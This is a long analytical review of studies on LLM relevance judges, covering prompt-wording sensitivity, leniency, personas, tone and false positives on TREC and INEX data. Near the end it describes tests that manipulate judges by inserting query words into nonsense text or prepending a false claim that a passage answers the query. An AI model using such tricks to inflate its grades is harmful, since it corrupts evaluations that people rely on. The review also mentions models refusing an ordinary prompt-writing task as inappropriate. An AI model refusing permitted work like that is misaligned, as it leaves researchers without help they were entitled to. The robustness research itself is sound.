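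The original also gives conflicting cues about the on-topic page. Its rule about using the information gives the page a 0, but "should never be shown" is a harsh description of a page that is merely unhelpful. The paraphrase drops that phrase. Thomas and colleagues present the two as versions of the same instruction and don't report checking whether both set the same threshold.

The toy model's normal curves, fitted to the original prompt's error rates, give an idea of how much moving the cut-off could change kappa if the order of the documents stayed the same. Kappa peaks at about 0.69, when the judge accepts about 66% of the documents, and drops to 0.50 if the judge accepts either 43% or 84%. Moving the cut-off could therefore produce most of the observed range. Whether it did is unknown, because Thomas and colleagues don't report the share of documents the judge accepted with each paraphrase.

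They also don't report how often two paraphrases gave the same document the same label. Two paraphrases that each have a kappa of 0.60 might lead to errors on quite different documents.

It is also unclear how anyone could pick the better wording by reading it. Thomas and colleagues found no practical effect of prompt length. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more systematic search for features of 50 judge prompts that went with higher agreement between models. Agreement was higher with stricter instructions about the output format, by 0.076 kappa for each step on a four-level scale. With other features of the wording held constant, the difference shrank to 0.031 and was no longer statistically significant. Prompt length again made no detectable difference.

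### Choosing a prompt on gold labels

If nobody can predict which wording will work best, researchers can test several and keep the one that agrees best with gold labels. But that wording may have come out ahead only by chance on the documents used to choose it.

Thomas and colleagues tested this by splitting the 3,000 pairs at random into two halves, picking the prompt with the highest kappa on the first half, and measuring its kappa on the second. They repeated this 1,000 times. Among the 32 templates, the selected prompt always scored higher on the second half than the template with no optional features. Among the paraphrases, the selected prompt scored higher than the original wording in 989 of the 1,000 splits. The same paraphrase had the highest kappa on the first half in 838 splits, so its lead was probably more than noise.

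This is good evidence that the choice carries over to new documents of the same kind, but weaker evidence that it carries over to new queries. The collection has about 250 queries, so the sample averages at least 12 documents per query, and a random split nearly always puts documents for the same query in both halves. Both halves also have the same high share of relevant documents.

Which prompt scores best can depend on that share. In the toy model fitted to the original wording, making the judge more lenient until it accepts 66% of this sample raises kappa from 0.64 to 0.69. If only 10% of the documents were relevant, the same change would lower kappa from 0.53 to 0.40, because most of the extra acceptances would be mistakes. A team that picks its prompt on a sample rich in relevant documents could choose the worse prompt for its real workload, and a split-half test on that sample wouldn't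 reveal the problem.

Bing's own gold labels are closer to real use. Employees and contractors provide many of them during their normal searches, and the public supplies others through feedback. At the time of the study, the collection held about 2.5 million pairs of results, one better than the other, from about fifty countries. Bing also regularly relabels a fixed set of queries. Those labels shouldn't change from day to day, so a change signals a problem with the labelling system. Thomas and colleagues say they have had to build harder gold sets over time, because better models make it more difficult to tell prompts apart.

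Few teams have comparable gold labels. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who write labelling prompts without them, points out that research on automatic prompt optimisation generally assumes such labels exist.

### Later attempts to repeat the test

The closest reproduction covers the best template but not its paraphrases. Keller and colleagues ran that template on the same 3,000 pairs with 11 open models. (They list the original judge as GPT-4.1, a model that didn't exist in 2023.)

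| Model | Kappa | Judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 labels | 0.64 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 33% |
| Mistral3-14B | 0.63 | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.64 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.71 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.72 | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.75 | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.77 | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 70% |

Llama 3.1 8B is a special case because it produced 1,515 generation errors. The other ten models, including three not shown here, had kappas between 0.63 and 0.80. That range is narrower than the one Microsoft got by rewording the prompt for a single model. The models with the highest kappa also had acceptance rates close to the assessors' 67%, so strictness probably affects kappa in this comparison too. Some of the improvement over 2023 could also be due to newer models having seen TREC-Robust's labels in training, since the dataset has been public for two decades.

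Alaofi and colleagues report how many passages each model judged relevant, which the paraphrase test does not. They ran three prompts on 4,222 passages from TREC's 2021 and 2022 collections. One prompt gives only the four grade definitions, another also asks for an explanation, and the third adapts Microsoft's best template, without the description and narrative. The table shows GPT-4's results, with false positive rates and kappas calculated from the accuracy, precision and shares they report.

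| Prompt | Judged relevant | False positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade definitions only | 53% | 35% | 0.47 |
| With an explanation | 31% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Adapted Microsoft template | 57% | 40% | 0.43 |

Human assessors judged 33% of these passages relevant. The share GPT-4 judged relevant nearly doubled between the second prompt and the third, but kappa changed by only 0.07. With the stricter prompt, GPT-4 made far fewer false positives but missed more relevant passages, and the two effects largely cancelled out in kappa. Some of Microsoft's 42 paraphrases could also produce different shares of relevant judgments despite similar kappas. But these three prompts differ in much more than phrasing, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

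The newer GPT-4o varied less, with shares from 32% to 41%. Claude 3 Opus ranged from 50% to 71%. All three prompts asked for grades, so graded labels can also produce many false positives, and they can change a lot when the prompt changes.

Other follow-ups, such as the UMBRELA experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues and by Farzi and Dietz, kept the wording fixed. The range of 0.50 to 0.72 therefore still comes from one 2023 model and one collection. Microsoft's experiment included no yes/no prompts or probability scores, so it can't show whether graded labels vary less with wording than those do. Arabzadeh and Clarke came closest to a broader test, using prompts that 15 people and 15 language models wrote for yes/no, graded and pairwise judgments.

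## Seventy-two prompts written by researchers and by models

Arabzadeh and Clarke's prompt-sensitivity study compares yes/no, graded and pairwise prompts directly. They write that yes/no and pairwise judging depend least on the prompt and graded judging most, but in their main table, agreement with human labels varies more across yes/no prompts than across graded ones in five of six rows.

### How the prompts were written

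The 15 people and 15 language models in this study each wrote their own prompt for every format, whereas Microsoft had paraphrased a single prompt. They all followed the same guidelines, which included examples from TREC's 2019 collection. All the people had published at least one paper at an information-retrieval conference, and most worked in three academic labs. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Two models never finished the task because they responded that it was inappropriate or kept generating questions about the examples. Arabzadeh and Clarke dropped the prompts of three people and three models, which left 72 of the original 90.

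Three models, GPT-4o and the smaller, open LLaMA 3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, then judged TREC's 2020 and 2021 passages with every prompt at temperature zero. In the yes/no and graded formats, the two small models labelled all 22,214 query–passage pairs that have human labels. To save computation, GPT-4o labelled only a sample of up to ten passages per query at each of the four grades. In the pairwise format, the models compared up to 30 pairs of passages per query, each in both orders.

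Because the writers worked independently, their prompts can differ in how they define relevance as well as in phrasing. The study therefore measures how much the result depends on who writes the prompt, which covers more than the effect of rewording.

### The text and the table

For yes/no and graded prompts, the table gives Cohen's kappa against the human labels. For pairwise prompts, it gives the fraction of pairs in which the judge chose the passage with the higher human grade both times. Variances are in brackets.

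| Judge | Prompts written by | Yes/no | Graded | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | people | 0.270 (0.098) | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.578 (0.139) |
| GPT-4o | models | 0.434 (0.003) | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.849 (0.000) |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | people | 0.167 (0.041) | 0.102 (0.003) | 0.330 (0.073) |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | models | 0.303 (0.010) | 0.033 (0.002) | 0.439 (0.066) |
| Mistral-7B | people | 0.243 (0.051) | 0.004 (0.005) | 0.442 (0.073) |
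| Mistral-7B | models | 0.405 (0.001) | 0.008 (0.004) | 0.574 (0.014) |

The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is easier to compare with the averages. For GPT-4o with human-written prompts, it is 0.31 for yes/no judging and 0.03 for graded judging. Only Mistral-7B with model-written prompts varied more in graded judging than in yes/no judging. Pairwise variance also exceeds graded variance in five of the six rows.

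The text also doesn't match the table for GPT-4o. Arabzadeh and Clarke describe its variance as consistently low, but the two largest variances in the table are for GPT-4o with human-written prompts.

A mislabelled column doesn't work as an explanation. If the bracketed figures were standard deviations, the 0.000 for GPT-4o would mean that twelve independently written pairwise prompts gave almost exactly the same agreement.

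The text might be describing variation relative to the average, which would make Mistral-7B far less stable with graded prompts, because its standard deviation of about 0.06 is many times its average kappa of 0.008. But the ratio is nearly meaningless when the average is so close to zero, and GPT-4o and LLaMA still vary more with human-written yes/no prompts than with human-written graded ones.

### Why the variances don't settle it

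The small models' graded labels agreed with the human labels little better than chance. A judge that gave every passage a 2, whatever the prompt, would have a kappa of 0 each time, and so a variance of 0. The low graded variances for Mistral-7B, and to a lesser extent LLaMA, may therefore reflect consistently poor judging, so they don't show that the graded format makes a judge less sensitive to prompt wording.

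Merging four grades into two raises kappa, sometimes by a lot, so the yes/no and graded columns are also on different scales. When Farzi and Dietz ran the UMBRELA prompt on FLAN-T5-large with TREC's 2020 data, kappa was 0.036 over four grades and 0.231 over two.

The effect of changing a prompt can also look larger on the two-class scale. Farzi and Dietz compared UMBRELA with a simpler prompt from the same software, using LLaMA-3-8B. On the 2023 data, the two prompts' kappas differed by 0.014 on the four-grade scale and by 0.065 on the two-class scale. Both prompts asked for grades, so the answer format can't explain the larger difference. On the 2019 and 2020 data, the kappas differed by at most 0.011 on either scale.

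The scale alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in standard deviation, as in GPT-4o's row for human-written prompts, but a few failing prompts could. If every yes/no prompt in that row had a kappa between 0 and 0.5, the variance could be at most about 0.07, even if the prompts were split between the two ends of that range. Unless the published variance of 0.098 is wrong, at least one prompt had a kappa above about 0.6 or below 0.

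A kappa above 0.6 seems unlikely, because GPT-4o averaged 0.434 on the same sample with model-written prompts, and the standard deviation was only 0.05. Nine working prompts at 0.45 and three failures at −0.27 would reproduce the published average and variance almost exactly. The three failures would then produce all of the variance. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would give, which could happen if a program misread the answers, for example by taking "not relevant" for "relevant".

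The pairwise figures in the same row fit a similar pattern. Eight prompts at 0.84 and four at 0.05 would give the published average and variance, and 0.84 is close to GPT-4o's average with model-written prompts. A judge choosing at random would pick the better passage in both orders for 25% of pairs. A judge that always chose the first passage would never do so, because its choice would change when the order was swapped. A score of 0.05 would therefore suggest a strong position preference or unreadable answers, not just poor relevance judgments.

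These reconstructions are only possibilities, but some prompts did lead the judge to return sentences instead of a single digit. Arabzadeh and Clarke cleaned these answers before scoring them, but don't say how they scored any that remained unreadable. Farzi and Dietz counted unreadable answers as 0, which affected up to 1.9% of LLaMA-3-8B's labels. This rule would make a judge look strict if the prompt often produced unreadable answers.

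GPT-4o's kappas are also hard to compare with the small models', because it labelled a different mix of passages. About 15% of the labelled 2020 passages have a grade of 2 or 3, while GPT-4o's sample was meant to have equal numbers at all four grades. A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% would have a kappa of 0.36 if 15% of the passages were relevant and 0.60 if half were.

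GPT-4o's row for model-written prompts is probably the fairest comparison of yes/no and graded judging, because neither average is near zero and neither variance suggests failed prompts. The standard deviation is about 13% of the average for yes/no judging and 15% for graded judging, which is too small a difference to matter given how coarsely the variances are rounded. The row covers one model and twelve prompts per format, so it is weak evidence for either claim about stability.

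Kappa also doesn't measure the share of passages a judge accepted. In the experiment by Alaofi and colleagues, that share nearly doubled between two prompts while GPT-4's kappa changed little. Arabzadeh and Clarke report neither the share of yes answers nor the false positive rate, so we can't tell from their results whether models accept too many irrelevant passages when given yes/no prompts.

Comparing a judge's answers with each other, instead of with human labels, would also favor some formats over others. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity, points out that a judge can become less sure of a "yes" without changing its answer, while a similar shift on a five-point scale may change the grade.

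Arabzadeh and Clarke released their prompts and data, which should allow a fairer comparison. Merging the graded labels into two classes would put them on the same scale as the yes/no answers, and the share of passages judged relevant with each prompt would show whether leniency changes. Reporting the median kappa as well as the average would limit the influence of failed prompts.

### Human-written and model-written prompts

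Model-written prompts had higher average agreement than human-written ones for every judge in the yes/no and pairwise formats. In the yes/no format, the advantage ranged from 0.14 to 0.16 kappa. It disappeared in the graded format, where GPT-4o's figures were identical for both groups and LLaMA did better with human-written prompts.

Arabzadeh and Clarke attribute the steadier results to more uniform wording. The people used more varied wording, while the models relied on standard phrases, especially in the system message, the part of a prompt that sets out the judge's role. Judges also gave more similar labels across model-written prompts than across human-written ones. Arabzadeh and Clarke measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can compare many sets of labels at once. Alpha doesn't use the human labels, so it measures consistency between prompts more directly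 than the variances do.

Fewer failures among the model-written prompts could also explain much of the difference, since a few broken prompts would lower the human-written group's average and raise its variance. In the hypothetical case of nine working prompts and three failures, the working ones have a kappa of 0.45, about the same as the model-written average. That would suggest that models write fewer broken prompts, but not better working ones.

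Model-written prompts are also a weak test of a judge's stability because their wording is so uniform. A team that asked several models to reword a prompt might get a dozen nearly identical versions and conclude that its judge was robust. For yes/no judging with GPT-4o, the standard deviation was 0.05 across model-written prompts and 0.31 across human-written ones, although failures may have inflated the 0.31.

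### Why UMBRELA did well

Some human-written prompts did well with all three judges, but no participant's prompt consistently excelled with all of them. UMBRELA's prompt, which Arabzadeh and Clarke added to the graded comparison, was one of the most effective with every judge. They suggest that breaking relevance down into parts, such as intent and trustworthiness, helps because it leaves less of the definition of relevance up to the model.

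Microsoft's experiment supports this idea, because asking for separate aspect scores raised kappa more than any other feature. UMBRELA tells the model not to write out its reasoning, but Farzi and Dietz found that LLaMA models often printed the separate scores anyway.

Their comparison with the simpler prompt gives the idea less support. That prompt has the same four grade definitions but leaves out intent and trustworthiness, and LLaMA-3-8B did about equally well with it on two of the three collections. The simpler prompt also asks for an explanation before the grade, which might make up for the missing steps.

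UMBRELA may succeed partly because it uses TREC's own grade definitions, so the judge works from nearly the same criteria as the assessors. In their summary of the guidelines given to participants, Arabzadeh and Clarke write that participants learned that 3 meant perfect relevance and saw examples, but they do not mention definitions for grades 1 and 2. A prompt without those definitions would leave the judge to decide where the boundary between the two grades lies.

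Despite its high agreement, UMBRELA was more lenient than people on older collections as well as in 2024. In a companion paper, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), Arabzadeh and Clarke compare its labels with the assessors' over three years of TREC data. UMBRELA gave 14,961 passages a 0, compared with the assessors' 17,376, and gave 3,063 passages a 3, compared with their 2,429.

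### Giving the judge a personality

Telling a judge to adopt a personality changes the prompt without changing the definition of relevance. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten personalities: a high and a low version of each "Big Five" trait from psychology. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, graded passages from three collections on the 0–3 scale. The low-agreeableness instruction is to "speak frankly, prioritize your own perspective, and question others' motives".

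This disagreeable judge's kappa was 0.007 to 0.048 higher than that of the same model without a personality in all 24 comparisons. High agreeableness lowered GPT-4o's kappa on all three collections. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models give high grades too easily, and that a disagreeable personality raises the threshold and removes false positives.

That explanation is plausible, because most passages in these collections are not relevant and a lenient judge would improve by becoming stricter. But Chen and colleagues don't report false positive rates or the share of passages that each personality accepted, and they call the mechanism an open question. For GPT-4o, disagreeableness raised ordinary kappa by 0.018 to 0.038, but raised quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, by only 0.002 to 0.010. So most of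 the improvement probably came from passages that had been one grade off. A small change in strictness could produce this pattern, but so could better judgment of borderline passages.

An agreeable personality isn't always harmful. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied judges that grade several passages in one prompt, where poor passages early in the batch can raise the grades of later ones. High agreeableness reduced the effect of the earlier passages in all eight test configurations for both Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5-turbo. The experiment measured how much the grades depended on the earlier passages, but not how accurate the grades were.

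In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) gave six models assessor roles such as subject expert or fact-checker. One role was deliberately mismatched, such as a nightclub interior designer for a query about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing. The models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, judged summaries of the documents. Their labels usually stayed close to those from UMBRELA's standard prompt. The roles mostly changed how strict the models were, how much evidence they required or how they interpreted the query, and few labels reversed completely.

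### Polite and rude prompts

The clearest measurements of leniency come from an experiment with tone in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026). Zhang and Li kept the grading instructions identical and changed only the surrounding text, using five levels of tone from rude to deferential and three wordings at each level. Eight newer models graded passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections. The table shows kappa with the neutral tone and the average change at the two extremes. The kappa is weighted to penalise larger grade differences more.

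| Judge | Neutral tone | Change if rude | Change if deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |

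With the neutral tone, DeepSeek's average grade was 0.54 higher than the assessors'. Both rude and deferential wording made it stricter, which brought its grades closer to the assessors' and raised kappa. Zhang and Li attribute the higher kappa to this change in strictness and caution that it doesn't show better judgment. For a judge that was already too strict, the same change would probably reduce agreement.

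They tested this explanation across seven judges, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it reasons before answering. Let Δ be the difference between the judge's average grade with the neutral tone and the assessors' average, and let D be the change in the judge's average with another tone. The change in the size of the gap is then:

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

If a rude prompt lowered DeepSeek's average by 0.10, the gap would shrink from 0.54 to 0.44. A would be −0.10, and kappa should rise. Across the seven judges and four non-neutral tones, the rank correlation between A and the change in kappa was −0.80. The correlation was still −0.68 when Zhang and Li measured A on one half of the queries and the change in kappa on the other half.

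This is good evidence that a prompt can change agreement by changing leniency, although the experiment doesn't completely isolate tone, because one rude version also tells the judge not to waste the user's time with explanations. The effect was small for most judges. Neither extreme changed kappa by more than 0.012 for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's large drop with deferential prompts came from one of the three wordings, which reduced kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. The other two caused no comparable drop. An automatic politeness classifier had given all three nearly the same score, so politeness doesn't explain the difference.

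## Passages wrongly called relevant: two 2026 studies of false positives

Yu and colleagues, unlike Arabzadeh and Clarke, counted the false positives from yes/no prompts and found many in all four small models they tested. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked three models for yes/no judgments of Wikipedia articles. One accepted most of the irrelevant articles that search systems ranked highly, while the other two rejected over a quarter of the relevant ones.

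### Two labels and four grades

Yu and colleagues had open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each judge TREC's 2019 and 2020 passages with two versions of the UMBRELA prompt. One version offered two labels, "Non-relevant" and "Relevant", and the other offered the usual four grades. A passage counts as overrated if the model's label is higher than the assessor's, and underrated if it is lower. For the two-label version, the assessors' grades 2 and 3 count as relevant.

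| Judge and collection | Yes/no: overrated | Yes/no: underrated | Graded: overrated | Graded: underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 2019 | 38% | 4% | 62% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2019 | 19% | 11% | 50% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, 2019 | 22% | 7% | 54% | 10% |
| Qwen-3-8B, 2019 | 21% | 6% | 47% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 2020 | 45% | 2% | 67% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2020 | 19% | 6% | 51% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B, 2020 | 22% | 4% | 55% | 7% |
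| Qwen-3-8B, 2020 | 23% | 3% | 45% | 7% |

In the yes/no format, every overrated passage is a false positive. Only 22% to 34% of the models' yes answers on the 2020 passages were correct. On the 2019 passages, about half of the best model's yes answers were correct.

The graded columns look worse, but four grades also leave more room for overrating. A graded judge can give a 3 to a passage that the assessor graded 2, but a yes/no judge can't overrate that passage because it already counts as relevant. Most of the errors were small. Irrelevant passages often got a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3. If every underrated passage was one grade too low, the overrated ones were 1.2 to 1.5 grades too high on average.

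To compare the formats fairly, Yu and colleagues split the models' grades into two classes at the same cutoff as the assessors' grades. The models then overrated a smaller share of passages than they did when answering yes or no directly. This comparison is the most direct support for the claim about yes/no judging, because it used the same models and passages and closely related prompts.

However, they don't report the merged percentages or how many relevant passages the graded judges missed after merging, so those judges may just have been stricter.

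Yu and colleagues suggest that language models may be better suited to coarse judgments, because the unmerged graded labels had more overrating and lower kappas than the yes/no labels (0.09 to 0.24, against 0.16 to 0.42). But merging grades usually raises kappa, and they report no kappas for the merged grades, so the comparison favours the yes/no format.

### Most passages can only be overrated

The gap between overrating and underrating in the yes/no columns is partly due to the mix of passages. In the 2020 collection, non-relevant passages outnumber relevant ones by nearly six to one. A judge with the same error rate on both kinds would overrate nearly six times as many passages as it underrated, even if it had no preference for yes.

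Dividing each model's errors by the number of passages on which it could make them gives a different picture.

| Judge | False positive rate, 2019 | Relevant passages missed, 2019 | False positive rate, 2020 | Relevant passages missed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52% | 14% | 52% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 41% | 22% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 28% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

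Gemma is clearly biased towards answering yes, and Qwen slightly so. Mistral makes mistakes about equally often on relevant and irrelevant passages, while Llama makes them more often on relevant ones. All four still called more passages relevant than the assessors did. This matters to anyone counting the relevant passages in a collection, but it is weaker evidence that the yes/no format pushes models towards yes. For three of the four, most of the surplus could come from inaccuracy alone, because the collection is full of irrelevant passages.

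### "Relevant" may include "related"

Some of the false positives may also come from mismatched definitions of relevance for grade 1 passages, which are on topic but don't answer the query. The graded prompt has a separate label for these passages, while the yes/no prompt doesn't specify whether they count as relevant.

These passages make up 17% of the labelled 2019 collection, and Llama, Mistral and Qwen overrated 19% to 22% of the collection, so the mismatch could account for most of their false positives. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the yes/no false positives had a human grade of 1 rather than 0, so the actual share is unknown.

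The mismatch can't explain all of Gemma's errors. Gemma overrated 38% of the 2019 passages, so even if it called every grade 1 passage relevant, more than half of its false positives must have been passages the assessors graded 0.

In the graded results, Llama and the human assessors also disagreed about which passages were related at all. Merging the grades removed at least 31 percentage points of Llama's overrating on the 2019 passages, because it eliminated errors where Llama gave a 1 instead of a 0 or a 3 instead of a 2. The assessors gave a 2 to only 19% of the passages, so at least 11% of the collection must have received a 0 from the assessors and a 1 from Llama.

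Choi's comparison of the topic and answer prompts suggests that better wording could remove the part of the excess false positives that comes from how the prompt defines relevance. A fair test of the yes/no format would specify the cutoff in the prompt, for example by stating that a passage on the right topic should get a no if it doesn't contain an answer. Yu and colleagues used only one wording for each format, which they list as a limitation, so their study doesn't show how much rewording the prompt would help.

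Even a full set of definitions doesn't fully settle which passages count as relevant. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than the small ones in the study by Yu and colleagues, with the UMBRELA prompt and four grades. Sonnet's average grade was 0.11 above the assessors' on the 2019 passages and 0.19 above on the 2020 passages. The small models were 0.46 to 0.90 too high on the same two collections. The comparison is loose, because Sonnet also received labelled examples from other queries and the test left out some passages.

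On the 2021 passages, the Sonnet judge was 0.34 too high. When the researchers added 16 labelled passages for the query being judged, the excess fell to 0.25. In the paper's main method, Claude Opus 5.5 writes small programs that grade the passages for each query. The same labels reduced that method's excess from 0.12 to 0.03. The researchers suggest that the guidelines alone don't settle where the assessors drew the lines between grades. That would fit a mismatch of definitions, but the Sonnet judge kept most of its excess even with the labelled passages.

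### High probabilities on wrong answers

If a model gave lower probabilities to its mistakes, an evaluator could have a person check the doubtful cases. Yu and colleagues tested whether models do this, using the probability of the label the model chose. The table compares passages correctly called relevant with false positives, with graded labels merged into two classes.

| Judge | Correct, 2019 | False positive, 2019 | Correct, 2020 | False positive, 2020 |
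|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.870 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.974 |

The largest gap was 0.038, and on the 2019 passages Gemma gave slightly higher probabilities to its false positives than to its correct answers. With yes/no labels, the average probability was above 0.95 for correct and incorrect answers of both kinds. Only 54% to 75% of those labels matched the assessors', so the probabilities were badly calibrated.

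Rechecking every passage whose chosen grade has a probability below 0.9 would therefore catch few of these mistakes. For Qwen's false positives from 2019, the average probability was 0.976, so at most 24% of them could have been below 0.9. The recheck would miss at least three-quarters of these errors, and at least 89% of Gemma's.

The probabilities may still be useful despite these averages. Values of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same in an average, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9, a large difference for ranking. Yu and colleagues don't report an AUC or a similar measure of how well the probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

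The probability of a grade also differs from the probability of relevance. A model that splits its probability evenly between grades 2 and 3 has a confidence of only 0.5 in either, although it gives no probability to the two non-relevant grades. Adding up the probabilities of the relevant grades, and separately those of the non-relevant grades, would better measure doubt about relevance.

Rewording a prompt is less likely to change a label when the model's probability is extreme. At a probability of 0.98, the log-odds are 3.9, so the shift of 0.5 in the toy example would not change the label. A small change in phrasing would probably leave most of these confident false positives in place. Removing them would take a change large enough to alter the relevance criterion.

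The models contradicted themselves more obviously in the pairwise tests. Yu and colleagues showed each model two passages that the assessors had put in different classes, in both orders, and required it to choose one. In roughly 30% to 45% of the pairs, the model's choice changed with the order. (The paper gives 24% as the lowest figure, but its other results for that model imply 30%.) In about three-quarters of the pairs where the choice changed, the model gave both choices a probability above 0.95.

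They treat these contradictions as ties and count them as overrating the worse passage. But a preference for whichever passage comes first would produce the same contradictions, even if the model didn't consider the worse passage relevant. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it picked the better one 85% to 93% of the time.

### Query words in passages that answer nothing

Matching words are a likely source of false positives, since a passage can repeat the query without answering it. Alaofi and colleagues noticed this pattern when they read through cases where models and assessors disagreed. GPT-4's false positives contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for the passages it correctly rejected.

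They tested the idea by building nonsense passages from 100 randomly chosen words and inserting the query at a random point. The correct grade for such a passage is 0. With a prompt that gave only the grade definitions, GPT-4 graded about 26% of them (roughly 14 of 53) as perfectly relevant. Scattering the query's words through the nonsense fooled GPT-4 less often than inserting the query whole.

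They also inserted query words into real passages that both the assessors and the model had judged irrelevant. More of these passages got a grade above 0, but usually only a 1. GPT-4o gave far fewer false positives than GPT-4, especially with the random text.

GPT-4 was less likely to give nonsense a top grade when the prompt asked for an explanation or used Microsoft's steps than when it gave only the definitions. Yet its kappa was higher with the definitions than with Microsoft's steps, though lower than with the prompt that asked for an explanation. A team that chose its prompt by kappa alone could therefore have preferred the definitions to Microsoft's steps without noticing this weakness.

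Another test began the passage with a false claim that it was "dedicated to the query" and contained the exact answer. Most of the large models ignored this claim when the rest of the passage was nonsense, with the exception of Cohere's Command-R+.

Yu and colleagues separated matching words from matching meaning. They took passages that both the assessors and the model had called non-relevant, and put one new sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

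- an answer that avoids the query's words, about "orange cyprinids" that keep getting bigger
- a sentence that uses the words without answering, by listing "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping
- the query itself

Most models gave a 1 or a 2 when the new sentence answered the query. Yu and colleagues interpret the shortage of 3s as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. But only the 1s are clearly too low, because TREC's definition of a 2 covers an answer hidden among other material, which fits a passage where one relevant sentence is followed by unrelated text.

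The other two versions should have stayed at 0. Gemma graded the word-grouping sentence about as highly as the real answer, and it gave a 3 to most of the passages with the query itself inserted. Qwen usually kept the word-grouping passages at 0, and Qwen and Mistral were relatively unlikely to grade passages as relevant because of the inserted query. Gemma also had by far the highest false positive rate on ordinary passages, which would make sense if it relies heavily on matching words, but four models are too few to establish the connection.

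The same kind of mistake still occurs in stronger models. One query in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* asks for the name of a baby nurse. One passage says the name Fatima means "baby's nurse". The assessor gave this passage a 0, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave it a 2. Errors this large were uncommon. On the 2022 passages, 4.9% of those the assessors had graded 0 got a 2 or a 3 from Sonnet.

Length and vocabulary both affect grades. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between active and passive voice made little difference, but summaries consistently got lower grades than the originals. Expanded versions got higher grades when the original grade was low, and sometimes lower grades when it was high. The results for expanded versions could be partly noise, because a passage graded 0 can only move up and one graded 3 can only move down.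 That doesn't explain why the summaries' grades consistently fell. Some summaries may have lost useful details, although Gemini also checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

### A lenient judge and two strict ones

Saha and colleagues used the INEX test collections, which have unusual gold labels based on highlighted text. In 2009 and 2010, assessors read Wikipedia articles and highlighted all the text relevant to a query. An article counts as relevant if it contains any highlighted text, however short.

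Saha and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini to judge whether articles were relevant. They gave each model the query, a description of what the searcher wanted, a more detailed narrative, and the article. The two GPT models answered yes or no. For Llama, the researchers used the probability of relevance and counted an article as relevant if it scored at least 0.5.

They tested all the known relevant articles and three groups of non-relevant ones. To form the groups, they merged the rankings of all the search systems that took part in INEX and took non-relevant articles from three ranges of the merged list. These are the shares that each model accepted in the 2009 collection:

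| Judge | Relevant | Non-relevant, ranks 1–100 | Non-relevant, ranks 400–500 | Non-relevant, ranks 700–800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 70% | 58% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 19% | 13% | 10% |

The 2010 results were similar. Llama accepted 94% of the relevant articles and 70% of the highly ranked non-relevant ones, while GPT-4.1-mini accepted 72% and 20%.

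GPT-4.1-mini labeled 39% of the relevant articles from 2009 as non-relevant, but labeled only 22% of the non-relevant articles near the top of the ranking as relevant, so a yes/no question doesn't always produce a lenient judge. The narrative also describes what the searcher wants, which makes a vague query a less convincing explanation for Llama's false positives than it would be if the model saw only a few query words.

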